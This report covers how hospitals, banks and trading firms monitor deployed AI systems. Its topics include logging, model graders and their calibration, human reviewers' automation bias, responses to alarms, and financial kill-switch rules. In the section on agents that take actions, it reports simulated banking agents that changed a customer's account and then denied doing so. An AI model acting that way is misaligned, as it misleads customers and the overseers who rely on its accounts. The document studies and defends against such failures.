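Changing the underlying model can affect quality more than changing prompts and data formats. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical tool that turns recordings of consultations into entries in the patient's chart. Three rounds of changes to prompts and data formats left the median score at about 84%. The next version used newer underlying models, and the median rose to 95%. Canvas had tested this change before release, but an unannounced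 model change could lower quality by as much. Writing the scoring criteria for the 823 test cases took 20 clinicians 919 hours, while running the test on another version costs about $3,600 in computing.

Deployers can monitor such a system in five steps: record what it does, run automatic checks before anyone relies on the output, grade a sample with a second model, have experts review part of that sample, and compare the rates over time.

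### What to record

If a doctor reports a wrong dose in a note, the hospital needs to know whether the recording was unclear, the software fetched the wrong part of the chart, or the model made a mistake. To find out, it needs a log of:

- the prompt, including standing instructions that the user doesn't see;
- the documents and data the model received;
- the exact version of the model and its settings;
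- the output;
- any tool calls, meaning requests the model sent to other software, and the replies;
- what a person changed before signing or sending the text.

Tracking edits is an easy but imperfect way to detect errors. Many edits only change the style, and a note may have no edits because nobody read it.

In one Hyperscribe note, a father's psychiatric problems appeared as the patient's own. The Canvas team traced this kind of mistake to vague instructions about speakers in one of the tool's internal prompts. The team rewrote the prompt and switched to a speech-recognition model that was better at telling speakers apart. If they had seen only the finished note, they would have had to guess the cause.

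Duke University's health system logs the use of Scout, an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's chart and cites a source for each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks in 11 months. Each log entry connects one user, one patient record, one response and its citations. Users can save and share prompts, and every saved prompt has an identifier, so Duke can find the people who used a faulty prompt and can rerun saved prompts after the model changes.

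### Checks before release

Software can catch some errors before anyone sees them. Scout checks that it has evidence from the chart before it answers. In May 2026 the Duke team found that the check ran too early, so a search that failed partway could leave Scout with no evidence when it wrote its answer. The team moved the check to immediately before the answer and added two tests that run before every release.

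Hyperscribe checks the format of the model's output and retries if the format is wrong. About 6.6% of attempts to write a note had at least one error, and retries raised the share that finished successfully to 99.6%. The format check can still miss errors in a note's content, such as a wrong dose.

Other checks use a language model to judge content. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the British bank NatWest built to question customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and send them to the right team. One check blocks attempts to manipulate the agent, another looks for invented content in its replies, and a third hands over customers who seem vulnerable or want to stop. In the bank's tests on prepared examples, the check for invented content was more than 95% accurate, but that figure may not hold for real customers.

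### Grading a sample with a second model

People notice many errors only when they compare the text with its sources, and experts can't do that for every output. Stanford Medicine uses a second model to grade some of the output of ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's whole record. Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025, and Stanford's Shah Lab counted more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026.

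*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways Stanford monitors ChatEHR, which performs seven fixed tasks, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and also has a chat window for clinicians. For the fixed tasks, Stanford builds test sets with answers that clinicians have checked, and reruns them whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model. For chat, it grades real conversations, because no test set can anticipate everything a clinician might type.

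The grading covers summaries, the most common request. Software splits each summary into overlapping passages of 500 characters and finds up to 200 similar passages in the patient's record. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether the record supports the facts in each passage. Another prompt sorts the unsupported claims into hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it.

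| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries graded | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The figures after launch come from a 10% sample of conversations. Unsupported claims fell from 2.49 to 2.33 per summary, but this may not be an improvement. If errors were spread randomly across summaries, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in eleven. The errors actually cluster in some summaries, so a chance difference of this size is more likely than that. The users also changed, from 150 volunteers to more than 1,000 clinicians. Stanford can reasonably conclude that quality didn't collapse when more people started using the system.

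This method checks only the claims in the summary, so it cannot detect omissions, such as an allergy that the summary leaves out.

### From flags to an error rate

A grader's flags are not a count of errors. Suppose that 1% of a hospital's notes are seriously wrong, and that the grader flags 80% of those and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 notes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
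| Seriously wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 5.75% of the notes, nearly six times the true error rate, and only about one in seven flags is correct (80 of 575). Because good notes far outnumber bad ones, even a small false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

If the hospital knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards. Let $f$ be the share of all notes flagged, $s$ the share of bad notes flagged and $a$ the share of good notes flagged. If $r$ is the true share of bad notes, then $f = rs + (1-r)a$, and so

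$$r = \frac{f-a}{s-a} = \frac{0.0575-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 0.01$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. To estimate $s$ and $a$, the hospital needs a calibration set of notes that both experts and the grader have judged. The paper also gives a confidence interval that accounts for chance variation in both the calibration set and the monitored notes.

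That interval matters most when errors are rare. If the grader flags 4% of good notes instead of 5%, the same 5.75% implies that 2.3% of notes are bad, more than twice as many. With 200 good notes in the calibration set, the hospital would know the false-alarm rate only to within about three percentage points. Experts would have to read nearly 13,000 good notes for calibration to estimate the share of bad notes to within half a point. They could get the same precision without a grader by reading about 1,500 notes chosen at random. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader is more precise than human review alone. In this example, human review alone is much more precise for the same amount of expert reading.

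The grader is more useful for deciding which notes experts should read. They could read all 575 flagged notes and correct the 80 bad ones. They should also read a random sample of the notes that the grader passed, so that the hospital can learn what the grader misses. If one note in a sample of 500 is bad, then probably about 19 of all 9,425 unflagged notes are bad, although the number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 100.

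### Why the grader needs monitoring too

If the share of bad notes doubles from 1% to 2%, the share flagged rises only from 5.75% to 6.5%. If the notes stay the same but a supplier update makes the grader flag 7% of good notes instead of 5%, the share flagged rises from 5.75% to 7.7%. An operator who watches only the flags would worry more about the harmless grader update than about the doubling of bad notes. To tell the two apart, the hospital can keep the grader's version and prompt fixed, and rerun the calibration set whenever either has to change.

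The calibration set can also go out of date when the model that writes the notes changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality as $J$, the share of good answers it passes plus the share of bad ones it catches, minus one. A perfect grader scores 1, a useless one scores 0, and the grader in the example scores 0.75. On a set of biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Reusing a single calibration for both models in that subject led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. A hospital that changes its note-writing model therefore needs experts to label some of the new model's notes before it compares error rates.

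Even a well-calibrated grader can miss a whole category of errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied graders for ambient scribes, which listen to consultations and draft notes. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and checked whether the grader scored the flawed note lower. Across eight grader designs, the flawed note scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

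Rewording the question or having graders vote didn't make the graders usable. They did better when they had to list the facts in the consultation first and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with missing facts and 6.2% of the complete notes, so it still missed most of the incomplete notes. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, which is a good reason to keep people involved.

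The same problem occurs outside medicine. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in South-East Asia. The agent's built-in grader used a rubric covering the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. In one batch of conversations, the grader found two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers identified. In another, it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects, so a dashboard based on the grader would have shown none of them.

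For financial uses, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating graders against examples rated by people and having experts check the graders periodically. NatWest's tests show why this should be done separately for each criterion. Its grader's yes-or-no ratings matched those of experts 79% to 92% of the time for criteria such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time for empathy and customer frustration. Empathy matters when a customer has just lost her savings to a scam, for example, so the bank can't leave that judgement to the grader.

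Simple agreement can also be misleading. If 99% of notes are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A grader that passes everything has a kappa of zero. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe how Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, requires a minimum level of agreement between human raters before it trusts automatic grades. If people can't agree on what counts as a good reply, there is nothing reliable to calibrate the grader against.

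### What experts and users add

Experts can notice errors that look plausible to everyone else. In April 2026, Duke clinicians tested a prompt for writing discharge summaries and found that the model sometimes misread dose descriptions and added up the doses incorrectly. Only reviewers who knew how doctors write these descriptions could see the mistake. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses, first in that prompt and later for all of Scout.

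Duke asks for more evidence as more people use a saved prompt. One person may use a prompt freely but must check every output. Before sharing it with up to about five people, a team has to test it on at least five patients, and the prompt must score above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance. For up to about 20 people, the team needs at least 30 test runs. Prompts open to everyone get continuing automatic checks. Two of the 752 saved prompts had reached that stage by August 2026.

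These steps are sensible, but the early tests are weak, and Yeh and colleagues say that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. With five patients, a prompt must have no failures to score above 85%, but one that fails one time in five would still pass about a third of the time. Even after 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%. The tests can catch a bad prompt, but showing that serious errors are rare requires monitoring in use.

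Users see far more outputs than experts do, but they seldom report problems. About 5% of ChatEHR users give feedback. Griot et al., in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, found that feedback on a hospital assistant fell after the pilot, as people got used to it. A drop in complaints can mean that quality has improved or that users have stopped reporting. Feedback is better for finding out what kinds of error occur. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), medication errors made up 18.5% of clinicians' safety-related comments. That percentage doesn't measure how many notes contain such errors, but a hospital might use it to decide that its experts should check drug names and doses first.

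A hospital also cannot easily judge its own error rate against published ones. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits, but differences in method could account for the gap. The safest comparison is between a hospital's own results this month and last month, using the same grader, instructions to experts and method of choosing notes.

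### Agents that take actions

A person can correct a bad draft before it does any harm, but a payment may be impossible to recover. An agent, which acts through software tools, therefore needs limits that hold even when the model is wrong:

- **Permitted actions.** The agent can use only the tools its job requires. One that answers questions about card delivery may need to order a replacement card, but it doesn't need to transfer money.
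- **Spending caps.** Ordinary software outside the model enforces a limit on each payment and on the total over a day. Without a daily total, an agent could get round the limit with many small payments.
- **Approval.** A person confirms any step that is expensive or hard to reverse, after seeing the exact details that the software will carry out.
- **Complete action logs.** The log records every attempt, including the ones that failed or that a limit blocked.

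Ryt Bank in Malaysia uses several of these limits in an assistant that makes payments. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the assistant turns a typed request or a photograph of a bill into a payment form. The bank's other systems check the balance, transaction limits and signs of money laundering, and the customer must approve, decline or edit the payment. Malaysian rules require a second form of authentication, such as a fingerprint, for a transfer to another person once the payment or the day's total exceeds 250 ringgit. Approval works only if customers read what they approve, so the bank could also track how often they edit or decline payments. A rate close to zero might mean that the assistant is very accurate, or that people tap "approve" out of habit.

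At Nubank, five AI agents handle customer support, including card delivery and debt. A model may repeat a request after an unclear reply, so Nubank designs its tools to make repeated requests have no further effect. This prevents a customer from getting two replacement cards, for example. The agents aren't allowed to tell a customer that something has happened until the tool explicitly reports success.

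In a randomised comparison with earlier versions, Nubank's card-delivery agent raised a customer satisfaction score by 37 percentage points and the share of cases resolved without a person by 29 points. Gupta and colleagues warn that a bank can usually raise satisfaction by passing hard cases to people, so it needs to watch both numbers. Neither number shows whether the agent's answers were true, since a customer may be happy with a false answer until she discovers the mistake.

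*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) shows why the action log matters. In simulated conversations, banking agents sometimes changed a customer's account and then told the customer they hadn't. A reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The scripted customers' questions may have encouraged these denials, so the study doesn't show how often they would happen at a real bank. But a bank could look for them automatically by comparing what the agent says it did with the log. Reviewers need the full log too. The study's author had to correct nine of their own judgements because the first review sheet left out an identity check that the bank's software had already run.

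### Private information in the logs

A log detailed enough to trace the cause of a wrong dose also contains part of the patient's medical history. Duke's log covers 37,002 patient records. Scout's users, who are staff, agree that Duke may log their activity for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development, but the most sensitive information is about patients.

Duke keeps the prompts and responses in a store meant for protected health information. Before the wider launch, its security office tried to make Scout reveal one patient's data in another patient's session and failed. The reviewers also found that one group with access had grown beyond 500 people and needed a better process for periodic review. When Yeh and colleagues later used a language model to sort the prompts by purpose, they gave it the text of each prompt but not the chart, the response, the record number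 or the user's identity. A grader that checks facts, however, has to see the patient's record, so it needs the same security as the assistant.

Ryt Bank went much further. When a session ends, its assistant discards the customer's messages, the model's interpretations and the details it extracted. This leaves less for a thief to steal, but it also removes evidence. Suppose a customer says she asked to send 20 ringgit and the assistant entered 200. The bank's payment records could show that she approved 200, but not what she had typed. Chua and colleagues say the system provides a verifiable audit trail, but without those messages the bank can't settle this dispute or count how often the assistant misreads an amount.

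Nubank records the inputs and outputs of every tool call, but masks sensitive fields, restricts access and sets retention periods to fit legal requirements. Masking has to leave the information needed for monitoring visible. For example, a reviewer can check a payment without seeing the customer's name but needs to see the amount.

A hospital could also keep some entries longer than others. It might delete the full text of most entries after 90 days and keep only the time, the model version and a list of actions. It would keep the full text of flagged entries for longer, along with a random sample so that it could still compare error rates over time. This would disadvantage a patient who complained a year later about a note that nobody had flagged. The signed note would still be in her chart, but the hospital could no longer tell whether the mistake came from the model or the doctor.

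## From an alarm to a decision: who acts, and how fast

Rao and colleagues report that one participant at the NIST workshops on monitoring complained it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". For example, a hospital might learn on a Friday afternoon that its sepsis score flagged only 70% of last month's cases before treatment, down from 80% at launch. Somebody then has to decide whether doctors should use the score over the weekend.

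### What to do after an alarm

The hospital should check the data first, because that is quick and everything else depends on it. For example, if the laboratory has switched its lactate results from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, every reading will be about nine times as large, and the scores will be wrong even if the model is sound. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that corrupted data and a real change in the world can look alike to a detector that tracks error rates. Retraining on corrupted data would fit the model to the corruption.

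The next step is to judge how serious the fault is by asking how many people it affects, how badly, whether it is still going on and whether anyone can undo the harm. A bank can reopen a wrongly refused loan application the following week, but once a hospital has missed a case of sepsis, it can't go back and treat it earlier. When the possible harm is grave and continuing, the hospital should limit it before looking for the cause. Whoever is on duty therefore needs the authority to pause the sepsis score, since the senior doctor responsible may be asleep, but the decision to restart it can wait for her.

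To find the cause, the team can compare the date of the drop with the dates of other changes, such as those to software versions, cut-offs and laboratory procedures. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, also suggests fitting a small "shadow" model to recent cases and comparing it with the one in use. If both perform badly, the problem may be in the inputs or the outcome labels. If the shadow model performs much better, conditions have changed and the old model is out of date.

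The cause largely determines which response makes sense.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More human review | The cause is unknown and staff have time | Reviewers miss errors too |
| A different cut-off in the model | Scores still rank people well but run too high or too low | It changes who gets a loan or extra care |
| A fallback, such as a checklist or a loan officer | The scores are unreliable but the work has to go on | It is slower, and staff may be out of practice |
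| An older version | The trouble began with an update | It doesn't help if the world has changed, and the supplier may have withdrawn it |
| Retraining | Inputs now predict outcomes differently, and enough recent outcomes are known | A lender may wait a year for the outcomes |
| Shutdown | The harm is serious and no safe fix is ready | Everyone loses the system's benefits |

The table omits raising the alarm's threshold because doing so does nothing for patients. The hospital should raise the threshold only after an investigation shows that the alarm was false or that the change it detected was too small to matter.

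A staged response doesn't always beat simple retraining. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that chose between retraining, alerting a person and going back to the old version, and compared it with six alternatives on 13 data streams. When retraining cost little, policies that retrained often did better, contrary to the researchers' prediction that the staged policy would never do meaningfully worse than the simpler ones. At higher costs, the staged policy beat retraining at every detected drift, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing, but only on four streams and within a limited range of costs.

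Their policy also tried out each new model on part of the traffic before full release. When a retrain was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, skipping this trial gave better results on 11 of the 13 streams. That weighting is far too low for a hospital, where a new version needs clinical review and some wrong predictions can kill. But while the new model is on trial, patients keep getting the old model's errors.

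The hospital also has to tell ward staff the same day that the score is unreliable and what to use instead. A bank should find the applicants whom a faulty model refused, decide their cases again and tell them the result. It can do this only if its log shows which version of the model decided each case. Some laws also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Both institutions should record when the alarm went off, who decided what and why, and whether the response worked. After a few years, these records will show how many alarms were false, which the hospital needs to know to set a sensible threshold.

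### Setting a threshold from costs

Katz would retrain a model when

$$P(\text{shift}) > \frac{\text{cost of retraining needlessly}}{\text{cost of failing to retrain}}$$

In Katz's example, retraining a model unnecessarily costs about $1,000 in engineers' time and risk, and an outdated model costs $500 a day. So retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay out of date for more than two days.

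Similar reasoning applies to pausing a system, except that both choices can hurt people. Suppose the sepsis score affects how many patients get treatment late each week. (The figures are invented.)

| Late treatments per week | Score works | Score has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using it | 10 | 20 |
| Pause it | 12 | 12 |

A failed score is worse than none because staff find the lack of an alert reassuring. Pausing a working score causes two extra late treatments a week, while keeping a failed one causes eight. If $p$ is the probability that the score has failed, the hospital should pause it when $8p > 2(1-p)$, which means

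$$p > \frac{2}{2+8} = 20\%$$

To get $p$, the hospital needs to know how reliable its alarm is. Suppose the score fails in 2% of months, and the alarm goes off in 80% of those months and in 5% of the others. Over 1,000 months, the hospital would get 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so the probability that an alarm signals a real failure is 16/65, or about 25%. The hospital should pause the score even though three alarms in four are false. But at 25%, pausing prevents only about one late treatment every two weeks, so the hospital loses little by spending a day on checks first.

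A good fallback lowers the threshold for pausing. If nurses can screen patients with a paper checklist during a pause, and this reduces late treatments from 12 to 11, then pausing a working score causes one extra late treatment and pausing a failed one prevents nine. The threshold therefore falls to 10%.

These costs are estimates, and *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) notes that practitioners may find the ratio hard to determine. Katz recommends doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. Here it would change if a working score prevented four late treatments a week instead of two, because the threshold without a checklist would be 33% and the hospital should keep the score running. The hospital therefore needs a better estimate of how many late treatments a working score prevents.

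How quickly an organisation acts also depends on whose losses it counts. A bank that counts only its own will be quick to pause a model that approves too many defaulters, but much slower to pause one that refuses creditworthy applicants from a particular group, because those applicants bear most of the loss. An ethics policy could directly change the threshold for pausing a model by requiring the bank to include applicants' losses.

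### How well human reviewers catch errors

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. In experiments, people often miss them, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny.

In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.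 Every physician had access to AI advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice hurting the other.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

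Drafts of messages to patients cause similar problems. In a simulation with 20 primary care physicians, four of 18 AI-written drafts contained errors. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error.

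People also pay less attention as requests pile up, which hospitals call *alert fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells an automated alternative to manual approval. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so people may be more careful when a real patient or customer is involved. But a clerk who confirms an agent's payments all day has a similarly repetitive job.

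Some evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed speech-recognition notes. A garbled word is probably easier to notice than a plausible but wrong diagnosis. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another randomised trial, this time in real consultations, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, although they may simply have made little use of them.

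A warning about the particular case can also help reviewers do better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). A hospital that adopted this system would also need to monitor the three rating models.

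In lending, a human reviewer can add bias as well as miss it. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants, as reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Some participants worked alone, some had advice from a biased model that used gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, but participants were no more likely to follow the fair one. Those without AI tended to favour women, while those with the biased model discriminated against women.

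Even when the model graded one applicant much higher, these reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the model.

Sending only the uncertain cases to a person saves time, but it doesn't remove this problem. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that if loan officers turn uncertain approvals into refusals more often for a protected group, that group can end up worse off than with the model alone. A bank should therefore compare overrides between groups, just as it compares the model's decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible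 biases.

Reviewers also need suitable working conditions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they must know that they may override the system, train on cases known to be wrong, and see the model's confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding must not damage their careers, as it could if managers judged them by how many cases they cleared. They also need enough time for each case. If two loan officers split 1,200 weekend applications and work for eight hours, they have 48 seconds for each one.

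### Approving each decision or supervising many

Having a person approve each decision suits work where mistakes are serious and cases can wait for review. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) classes bank lending as high-risk and gives a loan officer or risk manager the final say on each application, along with the power to pause the system if systemic bias appears. But an officer who sees one application at a time can't see a gap in approval rates between groups, so someone also has to monitor decisions across all applications to know when to pause the system.

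Supervising a stream means watching totals and samples, and stepping in when something looks wrong. One person can cover far more decisions this way, but will notice harm to an individual late, if at all. The damage depends on how fast the system works and how long it takes to stop. If an agent sends 300 payments an hour and its supervisor needs 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop it, 100 payments will go out in that time. A cap of £50 per payment would limit the loss to £5,000. If the bank can't accept that, it needs a lower cap, a slower agent or approval of each payment.

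Some systems are too fast for either kind of oversight. A card-fraud model has to decide while the customer waits at the till, and trading systems work faster still. In these cases, people set limits beforehand and review the results afterwards, but software has to enforce the limits, as automatic kill switches do in trading.

As people gain experience with coding agents, they tend to shift from approving each action to supervising the agent as it works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Anthropic's agent work without manual approval about 20% of the time, while experienced users did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

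Fewer, larger approvals may be a useful compromise. Anthropic's users rejected only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent submitted before starting work. Plans give people more to disagree about, so attention doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a bank might get more careful review by asking a manager to approve an agent's plan for handling a disputed payment than by asking her to confirm every step.

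### What developers and deployers each know

Even a reviewer with enough time and authority may lack the information to find a fault. Suppose a supplier updates the sepsis model and it starts to miss cases at one hospital. The supplier can't see the missed cases, and the hospital, which can, may not know about the update. The regulator often doesn't know about the update or the missed cases until somebody files a report.

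Both sides face legal obstacles to sharing what they know. Rao and colleagues cite work noting that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing. Monthly error rates and alert counts are usually easier to share than patients' records, and would be enough to reveal many problems. Contracts can require both sides to exchange these figures.

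| What the contract should supply | What the deployer can then do |
|---|---|
| Notice of each new version, with time to test it and the option of keeping the old one for a while | Rerun its own tests before switching, and go back if the new version does worse |
| Logs of inputs, outputs and model versions that the deployer can export | Trace a fault and find everyone it affected |
| Performance data by group and type of site, and news of faults at other customers | Tell a local problem from a general one |
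| A right to suspend use without penalty | Act on an alarm before it can prove what went wrong |

The right to suspend a system matters because it makes stopping less expensive. If a hospital must keep paying for a paused system, or prove a breach of contract before pausing it, managers will wait for stronger evidence before they act. The hospital should also agree to send confirmed diagnoses to the developer, because the developer can't otherwise calculate how often its model is wrong.

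A contract can't relieve the hospital of its own duties. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the health lawyer Alaap Shah says that laws written without AI in mind still apply to it. For example, a tool that influences a doctor's decision could become relevant in a malpractice case.

### Who pays for monitoring

A developer pays to look for faults, then risks lawsuits and lost sales if it reports what it finds. Much of the benefit goes to patients and other companies' customers, which helps explain the weak incentives workshop participants described.

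Deployers can also underestimate how much work human review takes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies to patients that AI drafted for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which added to the text they had to review. A hospital that counts only the time saved on writing would overstate the benefit.

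Small institutions have a stronger objection. They can't afford the specialists, and even if they could, they might have too few cases to detect a change quickly. Suppose a small hospital has ten sepsis cases a month and wants to detect whether the share its score catches has fallen from 80% to 75%. With the same kind of test as in the loan example, it needs about 1,100 cases from before the change and 1,100 from after it. Collecting the second group alone would take about nine years.

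A shared service could help with both problems. Fifty such hospitals would together see 1,100 cases in just over two months, and could split the cost of a statistician. The pooled figures would reveal a fault in the model that affected all the hospitals, but could easily hide a problem caused by a single hospital's laboratory.

Risk tiers also reduce the work. The hospital could check just once a year a tool that schedules meeting rooms, and save its effort for systems that affect treatment. But somebody has to assign the tiers, and a hospital short of money has a reason to call a system low-risk.

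Suppliers could do much of the remaining work. A supplier can test each new version once for hundreds of customers and already has staff who understand the model. But it has a reason to choose metrics that make its model look good, so customers or a regulator would need to specify what it must measure and be able to check the results. Small customers could negotiate these terms as a group, since one clinic has little influence over a large software company.

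A small hospital would still have to do some monitoring itself. It doesn't need a statistician to check every day that laboratory results are reaching the model, count the alerts on each ward, and give the nurse on duty a checklist and permission to switch the score off. A hospital that can't do this for a system that influences treatment probably shouldn't use the system.

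## Finance: trading controls, bank models and lending

EU and UK law requires trading firms to monitor their algorithmic trading, regardless of the cost. The requirement comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. It covers investment firms that use algorithms to place orders, whether or not the algorithms learn from data.

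While a firm is sending orders, it must monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder. The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk-control team must both do this, and the team must be independent enough to challenge the trader. Their software must produce an alert within five seconds of an event. The firm must also have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it is connected to.

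| Control | When it works | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages | Before an order reaches the market | Blocks or cancels the order |
| Limit on repeated executions | After a set number of repeats | Disables the system until a designated person turns it back on |
| Real-time alerts | Within five seconds | Prompt staff to investigate, and to leave the market if necessary |
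| Kill functionality | Immediately, in an emergency | Cancels unexecuted orders |
| Checks on the firm's exposure to losses | Continuously | Can lead staff to adjust or shut down the algorithm |
| Surveillance for market manipulation | By the start of the next trading day, or the end if the process is partly manual | Produces alerts for staff to investigate |
| Test of the plan for disruptions | Yearly | Shows whether the firm could shut down and recover |

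RTS 6 lets the firm set most of the numbers. For example, the firm must block orders of "uncommonly large" value, but it decides what counts as uncommon. The regulation does specify the kind of thing to measure, how quickly an alert must appear, who has to watch and what they must be able to do about it. A bank policy that only requires the loan model to be fair doesn't specify any of this.

The slower deadline for manipulation makes sense. Software can recognise a sudden flood of orders as it happens, but manipulation often depends on why somebody placed an order, so staff have to compare that order with the firm's other trading. The firm must also review its surveillance system once a year, including how well the system limits false alarms and missed cases.

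Trading venues must also watch their members' orders in real time, limit their flow and produce alerts within five seconds, under *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* in the rulebook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They can therefore catch some problems that a member's own controls miss.

The US market access rule, adopted in November 2010, concentrates on stopping bad orders before they are sent. A broker with direct access to a market must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look wrong or duplicated. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Just over a year after the rule began to apply, one of the country's largest brokers had the kind of failure it was meant to prevent.

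### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The account below comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the order's findings.

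The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had bought or sold, and didn't test whether the function would still stop when it should. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

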